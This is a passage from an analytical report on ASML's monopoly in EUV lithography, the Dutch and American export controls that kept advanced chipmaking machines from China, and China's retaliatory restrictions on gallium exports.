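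ASML says it first shipped an EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, 21 years after Intel formed its consortium. That October, Samsung announced that it had begun producing 7 nm chips with EUV, and TSMC followed in 2019.

### Why no rival followed

When Hetzner asked Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, about ASML's position in 2021, he said that "ASML stepped into that aggressively; others didn't." The remark is fair, but the others had good reasons for staying out. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, nearly all of it before there was a proper product to sell. The market was then tiny, with ASML selling 18 EUV machines to a few customers in 2018. A second supplier would have had to spend a comparable sum to compete for a share of those sales, with a machine that nobody had yet tried in a factory.

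A competitor would probably find the years of testing harder to replicate than the parts. Chipmakers need a machine that runs day and night for years, and many of its faults appear only once it is printing chips in large numbers. ASML's High-NA machines have taken a long time to develop even though the company already had a light source, mirrors, stages, suppliers and willing customers, and designed the new machine to share as much as possible with the old one. Its *Strategic report* describes almost ten years of work. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through High-NA machines by the end of 2025, but ASML still did not expect the machines to begin supporting volume production until 2027.

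Suppliers are another obstacle. Zeiss is the only company that makes EUV optics to this standard for production machines, and it developed them with ASML's money and to ASML's designs. The drive laser comes from Trumpf, a family-owned German firm that spent years adapting industrial cutting lasers to hit tin droplets. A rival would have to persuade such companies to work for it or train replacements, and then make all the parts work together. The Washington Examiner column *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* (August 2026) argues that copying single components would not be enough, because the light source, mirrors, stages, software and measuring equipment must keep nanometre accuracy at a commercial speed. The columnist owns shares in Nvidia and favours strict export controls, but ASML's history supports this argument, since the company had a working prototype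 long before it had a machine that chipmakers could use.

ASML also learns from its machines after selling them, because its engineers maintain them in customers' factories, diagnose failures and install improvements. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of all its sales, and in a results interview ASML attributed the strong service revenue to the growing number of EUV machines in use. Every installed machine therefore helps pay for the next generation and adds to ASML's record of what goes wrong, while a new competitor would start without that income or record.

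Hetzner reports that in October 2021 ASML expected to dominate EUV for at least four more years. Those four years have passed, and still no other company sells EUV machines.

### Output, prices and orders

ASML makes very few EUV machines. It booked sales of 327 new and used lithography machines in 2025, of which 48 were EUV machines. Those comprised 44 standard machines and 4 High-NA machines, up from 42 and 2 the year before.

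ASML's accounts do not list a price per machine, but it can be reasonably estimated. Revenue from High-NA machines rose by €0.7 billion in 2025 on two extra sales, which suggests about €350 million each. ASML reports €24.5 billion in revenue from machines, and Li (2026), who writes a newsletter on the chip industry, puts the share from all EUV machines together at 48 percent, or about €11.7 billion. Subtracting four High-NA machines at €350 million each leaves roughly €235 million for each standard EUV machine. The same calculation for 2024 gives about €185 million.

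ASML's customers got a better machine for the extra money, so the rise of more than a quarter in one year may not be simply a case of a monopolist raising its prices. ASML's management said on a call reproduced in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* that most of the standard machines it sold in 2025 were its newest model, the NXE:3800E. According to the annual report, that model prints 220 wafers an hour, against 160 for its predecessor, partly because of a more powerful light source. (ASML's chief executive gives 230 in the same report.) At 220, throughput rose by 37 percent, so a chipmaker may well have paid less for each wafer printed than before. The estimate is rough because ASML also sold some of the new machines in 2024 and counted part of its 2025 EUV revenue as upgrades.

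High-NA machines print fewer wafers an hour than standard EUV machines. The latest model, the EXE:5200B, prints 175 an hour, 60 percent more than the previous one, and ASML again credits a stronger light source. It costs about €350 million, roughly 50 percent more than a standard machine. A chipmaker gains from it only on layers that would otherwise need two or three standard EUV exposures.

Customers are ordering far ahead. ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, including €25.5 billion for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. The EUV backlog equals more than two years of EUV sales at the 2025 rate.

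Demand has since grown faster than ASML expected. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year, nearly 50 percent more than it sold in 2025. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027, for a total of about 85, and was considering a further 30 percent for 2028. Three months later it conceded that this would not fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML now expects 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, up from the €34 billion to €39 billion it forecast in January. Some customers have asked about machines for 2029 and 2030, but *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that these inquiries are not yet orders and that forecasts can change before delivery.

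ASML has so much unmet demand that if it lost a customer, it could sell the machine to someone else. This would weaken a buyer's threat to switch suppliers even if another company made EUV machines. But unmet demand doesn't protect ASML from the governments that control its parts.

### Who can stop an EUV machine

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the company has about 5,100 suppliers, and several of its most essential parts come from other countries.

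The United States has the strongest position. According to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026), the division that grew out of Cymer still develops and builds the light source in San Diego. A light source shipped from California is an American export, so Washington could require a licence for it under its ordinary rules. It needs the Foreign Direct Product Rule only to control finished machines that ASML sells from the Netherlands. If American officials held back light sources and spare parts, ASML could not complete new machines, and existing ones would gradually become harder to repair.

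Germany could do similar damage. Zeiss makes the mirrors in Oberkochen and Trumpf builds the lasers near Stuttgart, and no other supplier could quickly replace them. The German government can block a foreign takeover of such companies, but stopping their deliveries to ASML would be much harder, because most goods move between EU countries without an export licence. It would have to invoke a security exception against a fellow member state and close partner, so German officials can probably achieve more by talking to the Dutch government.

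China also has some leverage over ASML through the rare-earth magnets in its machines. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions in early 2024. China imposed them in 2025, then suspended them under a trade agreement. ASML saw no material effect on its customers from the restrictions, possibly because magnets are easier to stockpile than light sources or mirrors.

Casteels, a researcher in Antwerp, argues that ASML gives Europe much less power than its monopoly suggests, because part of the technology is American. He adds that less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, and that the Netherlands has restricted the company's sales to China only under American pressure. Export control is also a national matter in the EU, so the United States can deal with the Netherlands alone. Casteels thinks it would be much harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets, parts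 and cooperation than for the United States to do without Dutch consent.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, argue in Casteels's summary that if the United States needs Dutch help to keep ASML's machines from China, Europe has leverage. Casteels accepts the logic but replies that the leverage belongs to the Netherlands, not to Europe. That distinction may be narrowing a little, because in November 2025 the EU added some of the Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment to its common list. Every member state now requires a licence for those machines, though national authorities still decide on the applications.

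The sales figures are the weakest part of Casteels's argument. Leverage depends on foreign buyers, so having nearly all of ASML's customers outside Europe hardly weakens Europe's position. The difficulty is that TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the advanced chips that European companies buy, so a Dutch threat to withhold machines from them would endanger Europe's own supply. It would also give the United States a reason to withhold the light source.

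His point about American technology is much stronger, though it applies in both directions. Washington can prevent ASML from completing a machine, but it cannot produce one without Zeiss, Trumpf and the factory in Veldhoven. If it cut off the light source to punish the Dutch, it would also cut off new machines for Intel and for TSMC's and Samsung's American factories. Because any one of the three governments can stop a sale, the arrangement suits a policy of refusal, such as keeping EUV from China. It is much less useful for bargaining with partners, since carrying out the threat would hurt all of them.

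Europe has never tried to use ASML to obtain something from Washington, and every important restriction on the company so far has followed American wishes. The Dutch government's record shows how it has chosen to act under pressure. It is a matter of judgement how far it could resist with German support and a company that the American chip industry cannot replace.

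## The Netherlands and the United States keep EUV from China, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to China, but ASML never shipped it. The licence expired in June 2019 after months of American pressure, and the government did not issue another. Over the next five years the Dutch and American governments extended the controls to immersion DUV machines, which Chinese chipmakers already used and could keep buying while officials wrote the rules.

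### The licence that ran out

ASML has never named the buyer. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei identified it as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and dated the order to April 2018. SMIC all but confirmed this by telling a Chinese newspaper that delivery was at the "paperwork" stage, according to South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports* (November 2019). ASML needed a licence because EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries, not including China, coordinate their controls on dual-use items. Each member decides for itself whether to allow a sale.

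Most of the story of the American campaign comes from *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a Reuters investigation from January 2020 based mainly on unnamed sources. The sources said that American officials began looking for a way to block the sale in 2018 and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. During a visit in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. When Rutte came to the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might happen if China obtained the technology. A former official quoted in *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021) said that the United States had also sought an assurance from Japan that Japanese companies would not sell China next-generation lithography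 machines.

The Dutch foreign ministry's public database confirms the dates. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the ministry granted no other in the eight weeks it would normally take to consider a renewal. Rutte's visit fell within those eight weeks. Strictly speaking, the Dutch let the licence lapse, though Casteels writes that they withdrew it.

The Dutch government also avoided refusing outright. ASML applied for a renewal, and in November 2019 a spokeswoman denied that the company was bowing to American pressure, saying it was waiting for an answer. In February 2021, ASML told De Chant that the government was still processing the request. Leaving the application open blocked the sale without giving China a decision to protest against. That was probably useful, because China's ambassador had spoken publicly of possible consequences if the Dutch refused.

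Several people have confirmed the American pressure on the record. Pete Hoekstra, the American ambassador in The Hague, told a Dutch newspaper in January 2020 that the United States did not want such sensitive technology to go to China, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020). ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in December 2022 that the Dutch had restricted EUV exports following American pressure, in remarks reported by Reuters and relayed in *Dutch Chip Equipment Maker ASML's CEO Pushes Back Against US Export Rules*, a post by hackingbear on the technology site Slashdot.

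There is much less evidence for the intelligence report and its influence on Rutte. Reuters learned of the report from one former official, and the Dutch government would say only that it has sovereign discretion over licences. Still, the sequence of events supports James Andrew Lewis of CSIS, who told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the sale if left to themselves. The government had granted this licence once and then stopped, with no public change in its policy.

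### How Washington could press an ally

The simplest legal route was through the American parts in the machine. In answers to parliament, the Dutch minister Kaag (2020, *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*) explains that a product made abroad generally needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up at least 25 percent of its value. The US Commerce Department audited ASML's EUV machine, and one of Reuters' sources said it was below the threshold. The light source from San Diego is essential, but the rule is based on value, and most of the machine's parts come from Europe.

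The United States could also have stopped American parts from reaching ASML. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, a senior American official told Dutch diplomats in 2019 that "good allies do not sell this type of equipment to China", and pointed out that ASML depended on crucial American components. Carrying out the threat would have stopped the machine for SMIC, but it would also have halted machines for ASML's other customers.

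The Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply even when the share of American parts is small, but it was much narrower in 2019. The United States widened it in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, and again in 2022, but those versions mainly covered chips and supercomputers. Using the rule against ASML would have meant overruling an allied government on a product made in its own country. It would also have given European companies a reason to remove American technology from their products.

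An intelligence briefing raised none of these legal problems, but it could only persuade, and it worked best where agreeing cost little. Agreeing to withhold EUV cost very little. Wennink said in January 2020 that the missing licence would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, because other customers would take the machine. Restricting DUV would cost more, because ASML had a large and growing business selling those machines to China.

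### From EUV to DUV

The controls then spread from one type of machine to several. The table lists the models that each step covered. (NXT is ASML's name for its main line of immersion DUV machines, and higher numbers are generally newer.)

| Date | Step | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Dutch licence expires | EUV |
| October 2022 | US rules | American tools for making advanced chips |
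| January 2023 | US, Dutch and Japanese understanding | Unpublished, probably EUV and immersion DUV |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence requirement | NXT:2000i and later |
| October 2023 | US licence requirement | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for certain advanced factories |
| January 2024 | ASML discloses partial withdrawal of a Dutch licence | Some NXT:2050i and 2100i shipments |
| September 2024 | Dutch licence requirement | NXT:1970i and 1980i |

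The rules of 7 October 2022 were the largest change. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they targeted factories in China making processors at 16 or 14 nm or below with modern three-dimensional transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, or storage chips (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories that met these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support production at these factories, even if the equipment was foreign and outside American jurisdiction.

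CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* uses SMIC to illustrate the American controls. SMIC's factories for 14 nm chips could no longer expect to receive any American equipment, while its 28 nm factories could still buy general-purpose tools but not those used only for advanced chips. The paper also explains why the United States needed Dutch and Japanese help. China might have taken decades to replace the American tools on its own, but only a year or two if Dutch or Japanese companies developed substitutes.

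An American official asked the Dutch government in June 2022 to stop DUV sales too, Bloomberg reported, but the government was reluctant. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*, trade minister Schreinemacher (2022) confirmed regular talks with Washington but would not say what the June conversation had covered. Late that year she said publicly that the United States should not expect the Netherlands to adopt its approach without question, according to SupplyChainBrain. She was also wary of negotiating through the EU, in case a European deal traded away the DUV machines and left the Netherlands worse off.

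By late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached an agreement, though some officials told CSIS they preferred to call it an "understanding". The governments published no text, probably to give China less to retaliate against. People who knew the terms told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography and keep their companies from supplying replacements for the American tools. CSIS inferred from the American thresholds that the restrictions would start at immersion DUV. Wennink said ASML had no one at the negotiations (Meyer, 2023, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S*). Japan, whose company Nikon also makes immersion machines, began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

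### Where the Dutch drew the line

The Netherlands controlled DUV machines through a national rule. The natural route would have been to add them to the Wassenaar list, but its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them, as the minister told parliament in the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a letter of 8 March. The Dutch based the rule on a provision on public security. CSIS had expected them to use a narrower EU provision on weapons of mass destruction, and thought this partly explained why American officials talked so much about Chinese nuclear and missile research.

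The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in force from 1 September, does not mention China and applies to all exports outside the EU. For DUV machines it sets two technical tests. One is resolution, calculated with the Rayleigh criterion. A machine falls under the rule if it can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, with k1 fixed at 0.25, the physical minimum. For an immersion machine this gives

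0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres,

which is well inside the limit. A dry DUV machine, which has air instead of water between lens and wafer and a numerical aperture of about 0.93, comes out at 52 nanometres and escapes. The Wassenaar list has the same limit of 45 nanometres but sets k1 at 0.35, which puts the immersion machine at 50 nanometres and leaves it uncontrolled. Changing that one constant was enough to move the line from EUV to immersion DUV.

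The other test is overlay, or how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed, which matters most for multi-patterning. The 2023 rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which meant the NXT:2000i and its successors. The rule was published on 30 June, and three days later China announced its first controls on gallium.

The Dutch rule did not at first cover the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made using ASML's immersion machines. On 17 October the United States began requiring an American licence to send the 1970i and 1980i to certain advanced Chinese factories. Tech Wire Asia (2024) connects this to the American parts in the 1980i. In 2019 American parts had made up too small a share of the EUV machine to meet the 25 percent threshold. Washington had now lowered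 that threshold to zero for this equipment when it was bound for such factories, so a single controlled American component was enough to require a licence.

The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controls itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the Dutch rule to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) described this as a technical change with no expected effect on the company's finances. But the requirement became broader, because the American rule had applied only to a limited number of factories. The new minister, Reinette Klever, stressed in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands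 export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the measure was not an export ban, since officials would judge each application separately.

A Dutch licence did not guarantee delivery either, because the 2023 rule lets the minister withdraw one for reasons of foreign or security policy. ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January, that the government had withdrawn permission for some shipments of the NXT:2050i and 2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. According to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024), the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had called the Dutch government about the remaining deliveries, and Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. ASML confirmed that it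 had spoken with the US government, though only about the scope of the American rules. A year later the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard".

### The rush to buy

ASML's sales to China rose steeply while the controls tightened. The figures below are rounded from its annual accounts and include servicing as well as machines of every type.

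| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15 percent |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14 percent |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26 percent |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36 percent |

The timing of China's purchases in 2023 suggests stockpiling. Bloomberg reports that China's share of ASML's quarterly sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 24 percent in the second and nearly half in the third. The Dutch rule took effect in September, but ASML had licences to keep delivering controlled machines until the end of December. From July to November, Chinese imports of lithography machines rose more than fivefold to $3.7 billion.

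Stockpiling explains only part of the rise in ASML's sales to China. ASML said at the time that it had filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years, and that it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Most of its Chinese business also remained legal. Wennink told investors in October 2023 that the new restrictions would affect at most 15 percent of sales in China, where many factories make older kinds of chip. That helps explain why sales kept rising in 2024, after the most advanced immersion machines had come under export controls. Chinese companies were also buying heavily from other toolmakers. Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024) reports that they spent a record $26 billion on chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of that year.

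The extra sales later caused a dispute about whether ASML had kept to the spirit of the January 2023 understanding. A Dutch book by two former Bloomberg journalists, Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, says there was a gentleman's agreement that, until the rules took full effect, ASML would deliver only the DUV machines it was contractually bound to supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book claims that ASML sold more than this and that Rutte told Wennink the government felt misled. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) denies that the company knowingly broke any agreement with any government. The sales figures cannot settle the dispute because they do not separate old contracts from new ones.

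The long notice before the DUV controls worked against their purpose because it gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines. The Dutch minister announced the controls in March 2023, and deliveries ended ten months later. The 2024 extension took effect one day after publication. China could not stockpile EUV machines because the Dutch had stopped the first one before it left. Stockpiled DUV machines still need constant maintenance. By April 2024, American officials were pressing the Dutch to restrict that too, according to Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*.

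### Would China build its own?

Wennink publicly opposed the DUV controls and warned that they could backfire. He told Bloomberg in 2023 that the more pressure other countries put on China, the more likely it was to redouble its efforts. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. He also thought the burden was unfair. In late 2022 he said that China accounted for 15 percent of ASML's sales, but 25 or sometimes more than 30 percent of sales at American toolmakers, which had gained from the EUV restrictions by selling alternative technology.

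American supporters of the controls answered that China would need many years however hard it tried. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that building comparable equipment would take at least a decade, according to Slashdot's *The Tech Cold War's 'Most Complicated Machine' That's Out of China's Reach* (2021). De Chant's interviewees pointed to obstacles that had also deterred ASML's commercial rivals, such as ASML's dependence on specialised suppliers. Harry Levinson, who once led lithography research at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, argued that even if spies stole everything Zeiss knew, China would still face the problem of making the mirrors. SMIC would then have to learn to use the machine, which had taken Samsung and TSMC years.

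Both sides could be right, since a ban can spur a rival on and still delay it for years. It is unclear from the evidence of this period how much of China's effort the controls caused. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, well before SMIC placed its order. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) traces a more intense programme to 2019, with large bonuses for engineers who had worked abroad. That year the EUV licence lapsed and the United States blacklisted Huawei, so China had more than one reason to speed up. By early 2025 the programme had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

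Wennink's argument seems stronger for DUV than for EUV. Chinese chipmakers had never had an EUV machine, so refusing to sell them one left no ASML business for a Chinese toolmaker to take over. In DUV, CSIS estimated in 2023 that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese lithography company, was more than fifteen years behind ASML and Nikon. Few customers would have chosen its machines freely, but once Chinese chipmakers could no longer count on buying from ASML, they had a reason to help a domestic supplier improve.

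## China restricts gallium, 2023 to 2024

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule on immersion DUV machines, China announced that exporters would need a licence to sell gallium abroad. In December 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for licences to sell to the United States. China could do this because its alumina refineries produced about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a share they had reached in little more than a decade.

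### How refineries capture gallium

Nobody mines ore just for its gallium. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne on average. At the Chinese price of June 2023, $240 a kilogram, that gallium would have been worth $12, but a refinery would extract much less than the full 50 grams. The US Geological Survey's January 2025 gallium summary estimates that less than 10 percent of the gallium in the world's bauxite and zinc ores is potentially recoverable (Dair, 2025).

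Gallium can be recovered because it builds up in the liquid that refineries use to turn bauxite into alumina, the white oxide from which smelters make aluminium. In the Bayer process, a refinery dissolves the ore in caustic soda under pressure, removes the undissolved solids, and lets pure alumina settle out at atmospheric pressure. It then reuses the remaining liquid, called liquor, on the next batch. According to the patent *Recovery of gallium*, most of the dissolved gallium stays in the liquor when the alumina comes out. Each batch adds a little more, until the liquor contains around 200 parts per million.

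The refinery captures the gallium by running some of the liquor through columns of resin that binds gallium in preference to aluminium. It then washes the gallium off the resin, recovers it as metal, and returns the liquor to the alumina process. Vanadium also sticks to the resin, and the resin degrades with use, so a capture circuit costs money to run as well as to build.

Primary gallium is about 99.99 percent pure, which is not pure enough for semiconductors. Specialised companies refine it to 99.9999 or 99.99999 percent, known as six or seven nines. In 2019 about 98 percent of the gallium metal used in the United States had a purity of seven or eight nines, according to the US Geological Survey's yearbook for that year.

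Supply therefore depends on how much alumina the world's refineries make and how many of them have installed a capture circuit. A higher gallium price has almost no effect on alumina output, since no company would refine another tonne of bauxite for a dollar's worth of gallium. It can lead refineries to install capture circuits, but this happens slowly. The US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that a 10 percent price rise increases gallium supply by about 4 percent in the short run and 5.5 percent in the long run.

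A country doesn't need its own bauxite to produce gallium. China imports much of its bauxite, and Guinea supplied 56 percent of those imports in 2022. Some of the gallium that China now restricts presumably came from Guinean ore.

### How China came to produce nearly all of it

China's aluminium output rose almost tenfold, from 4.2 million tonnes in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, helped by subsidies and tax incentives, according to *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs. Gallium output grew much faster, rising twentyfold from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. Growth in aluminium alone cannot explain that increase, so a much larger share of Chinese refineries must have begun to capture the gallium passing through them.

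Accounts differ on how strongly the government pushed for this. Funaiole and colleagues write that it required aluminium producers to create the capacity to extract gallium. According to Microwave Journal's *The Need to De-risk Gallium Material Supply Chains*, state support encouraged Chalco, the largest producer, and others to install the equipment. The immediate aim was to supply China's new LED and display industries, which needed gallium for their chips. The state also supported demand for gallium by subsidising Chinese LED companies. These companies invested $16.7 billion in wafer and chip production in 2009 and 2010, and subsidies made up as much as 85 percent of some companies' revenue.

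By 2014 the LED programme had run into overcapacity and poor quality, and China scaled it back, but the gallium circuits remained. China's capacity for primary gallium grew from 140 tonnes a year in 2010 to about 600 tonnes by 2016. A large world surplus began in 2012, according to the Geological Survey's 2021 gallium summary. In 2017 low-grade gallium cost only about $140 a kilogram in China. Producers elsewhere cut their output or stopped production.

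| Country | Stopped primary production | Idle capacity in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2013 | 25 tonnes a year |
| Hungary | 2015 | 8 tonnes a year |
| Germany | 2016 | 40 tonnes a year |
| Ukraine | 2019 or 2022 | 15 tonnes a year |

The dates come from successive editions of the same summary. The 2021 edition gives 2019 for Ukraine's closure, but later editions give 2022 as more likely and link the closure to the Russian invasion. If that is right, Chinese competition was not the main cause. The United States had produced no primary gallium since 1987, long before China was important in this market.

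In 2022 China produced 628 of the world's 638 tonnes of gallium. The evidence suggests that this dominance was more a side effect than the result of a plan.

 

Funaiole and colleagues, who regard the dependence as a security threat, write that China gained control of gallium indirectly, through aluminium. China wanted cheap aluminium and an LED industry, and it subsidised both until foreign gallium plants could no longer compete. Their owners did not reopen them when the Chinese gallium price recovered to about $200 in 2018.

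China is much less dominant in the later steps. Around 2022, companies outside China refined about 125 tonnes of high-purity gallium a year, 100 of them in Japan, and recovered another 105 tonnes from factory scrap. But they had only 10 tonnes of primary metal from outside China, so Japanese refineries depended on Chinese metal to supply American chipmakers.

### The licence requirement of 2023

China's Ministry of Commerce issued the notice, *关于对镓、锗相关物项实施出口管制的公告* (2023), on 3 July 2023, and it took effect on 1 August. It covers gallium metal and seven gallium compounds, including the gallium nitride in power converters and the gallium arsenide in lasers. It also covers six products of germanium, a metal used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Exporters must apply through the provincial commerce office and submit the contract, a technical description of the goods, proof of the end user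 and end use, and information about the importer. The ministry must refer exports with a major effect on national security to the State Council, China's cabinet.

Exporters needed a licence for each transaction, and the review could take 60 working days (about three months) or longer, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Latest Export Control Measures On Gallium And Germanium* (2023). The end user also had to promise not to change the use of the material or resell it without the ministry's approval.

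These conditions were hardest on anyone building up a stock, because a trader buying gallium for a warehouse has no end user to name. Dair reports that the rule made it difficult to rebuild the limited stocks outside China. American users held about 2.8 tonnes at the end of 2022, enough for roughly seven weeks. The US Defense Department had a strategic stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited in the United Nations University's *China has banned US exports of key minerals for computer chips*.

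### Prices and shipments to the end of 2024

The price of primary gallium in China rose by 75 percent in the sixteen months after June 2023.

| Date | Price in China, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | $240 |
| January 2024 | $325 |
| June 2024 | $380 |
| October 2024 | $420 |

Dair attributes the rise to worries about supply and to shrinking stocks abroad. These probably explain only part of it, because an export restriction normally lowers the domestic price by keeping more of the product at home, and Chinese output also grew by about a fifth in 2024. Rising demand inside China may have contributed. Prices abroad had risen further by the end of the year. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole report a later increase that implies a price outside China of up to about $600 at the start of 2025.

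China's recorded exports of gallium, counting both metal and the gallium in wafers, fell from 122 tonnes in 2022 to 60 tonnes in 2023. Exports must have slowed before the licence requirement took effect in August 2023, because at the 2022 rate they would have reached 71 tonnes by the end of July. They fell again in the months after August, then recovered in 2024 as officials granted licences.

American imports of gallium metal hardly changed, at 11.4 tonnes in both 2022 and 2023 and an estimated 11 tonnes in 2024, worth about $4 million, even though Chinese customs data showed that direct shipments from China had almost stopped. Japan, Germany and Canada were also major suppliers. Wafer imports were worth more, about $140 million in 2024, and fell more steeply. The gallium in imported gallium arsenide wafers fell from 82 tonnes in 2022 to 55 tonnes in 2023, according to USGS figures that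 exclude cheap scrap.

Reported American gallium consumption went from 19.7 tonnes in 2022 to 19.2 in 2023 and about 19 in 2024. Gallium had become more expensive in China and harder to stockpile, but there is no sign in these figures that American factories were running out of it.

### The two clauses of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced new controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The next day China's Ministry of Commerce issued Announcement No. 46, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46*, which took effect immediately. It has two main clauses, which many accounts conflate.

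The military clause prohibits the export of any item on China's dual-use control list to American military users or for military uses, without exception. The gallium clause "in principle" does not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and it requires stricter checks on graphite. A company that makes LEDs for car headlights therefore faces a presumption of denial, rather than the outright prohibition that applies to a company that makes radar chips for the US Navy.

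Funaiole and colleagues point out that many companies that supply gallium nitride chips to the American military depend on civilian customers for much of their revenue. Such a supplier might have trouble proving that a shipment of gallium would go only into its civilian products. The distinction between civilian and military use mattered again in November 2025, when China suspended the gallium clause for a year but left the military clause in force (Xinhua, *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US*, 2025).

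Under the notice, anyone in any country who passes the restricted Chinese goods on to an American buyer can also face legal action. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* notes that earlier Chinese export rules did not ban re-export so broadly. The United States has long made similar claims over American goods abroad. A Chinese court would struggle to punish a trader in Germany, but the ministry can restrict or stop the trader's future supplies, which is a serious penalty because China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium.

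The re-export clause applies to items "originally produced" in China. It does not mention foreign products made from Chinese gallium, such as a wafer that a Japanese company grows from Chinese metal. On a plain reading, the company could still sell that wafer to an American customer, although it might hesitate to risk a violation.

### Retaliation or national security?

China gave national security as its reason both times, and in 2024 it added international obligations such as non-proliferation. Many observers instead saw the controls as retaliation. The American law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that the first controls appeared "calculated to respond" to the chip restrictions of the United States and its allies. Chinese state media also presented the first controls as a direct response, according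 to Funaiole and colleagues.

The dates support this reading. China announced the gallium licences three days after the Dutch rule, controls on graphite three days after the American rules of 17 October 2023, and Announcement No. 46 one day after the American controls of December 2024. The antimony controls are an exception. China announced them on 15 August 2024, and Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, lists no new American chip rule shortly before then.

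China may have decided on the restrictions well before it announced them. The 2023 notice needed State Council approval and contained detailed product codes, most of which seem to have been created for it, according to *中国商務部によるガリウム及びゲルマニウム関連品目の輸出規制について* (2023) by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC. Officials could hardly have done all that in the three days between the Dutch export rule on chipmaking machines and the notice. But they could have prepared a response in advance, since the Dutch minister had announced the coming rule in March.

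The security argument has some substance. Gallium compounds are important in military radar, and the Wassenaar Arrangement already controls several of them. In August 2022 the United States announced controls on gallium oxide because chips made from it could greatly improve military equipment. But CISTEC found that China's list is generally broader than Wassenaar's. Wassenaar doesn't list gallium metal, and it controls gallium nitride only in certain advanced forms, whereas China's list includes powder and scrap. China could answer that controlling the compounds achieves little if a foreign buyer can import the metal and make the compounds itself.

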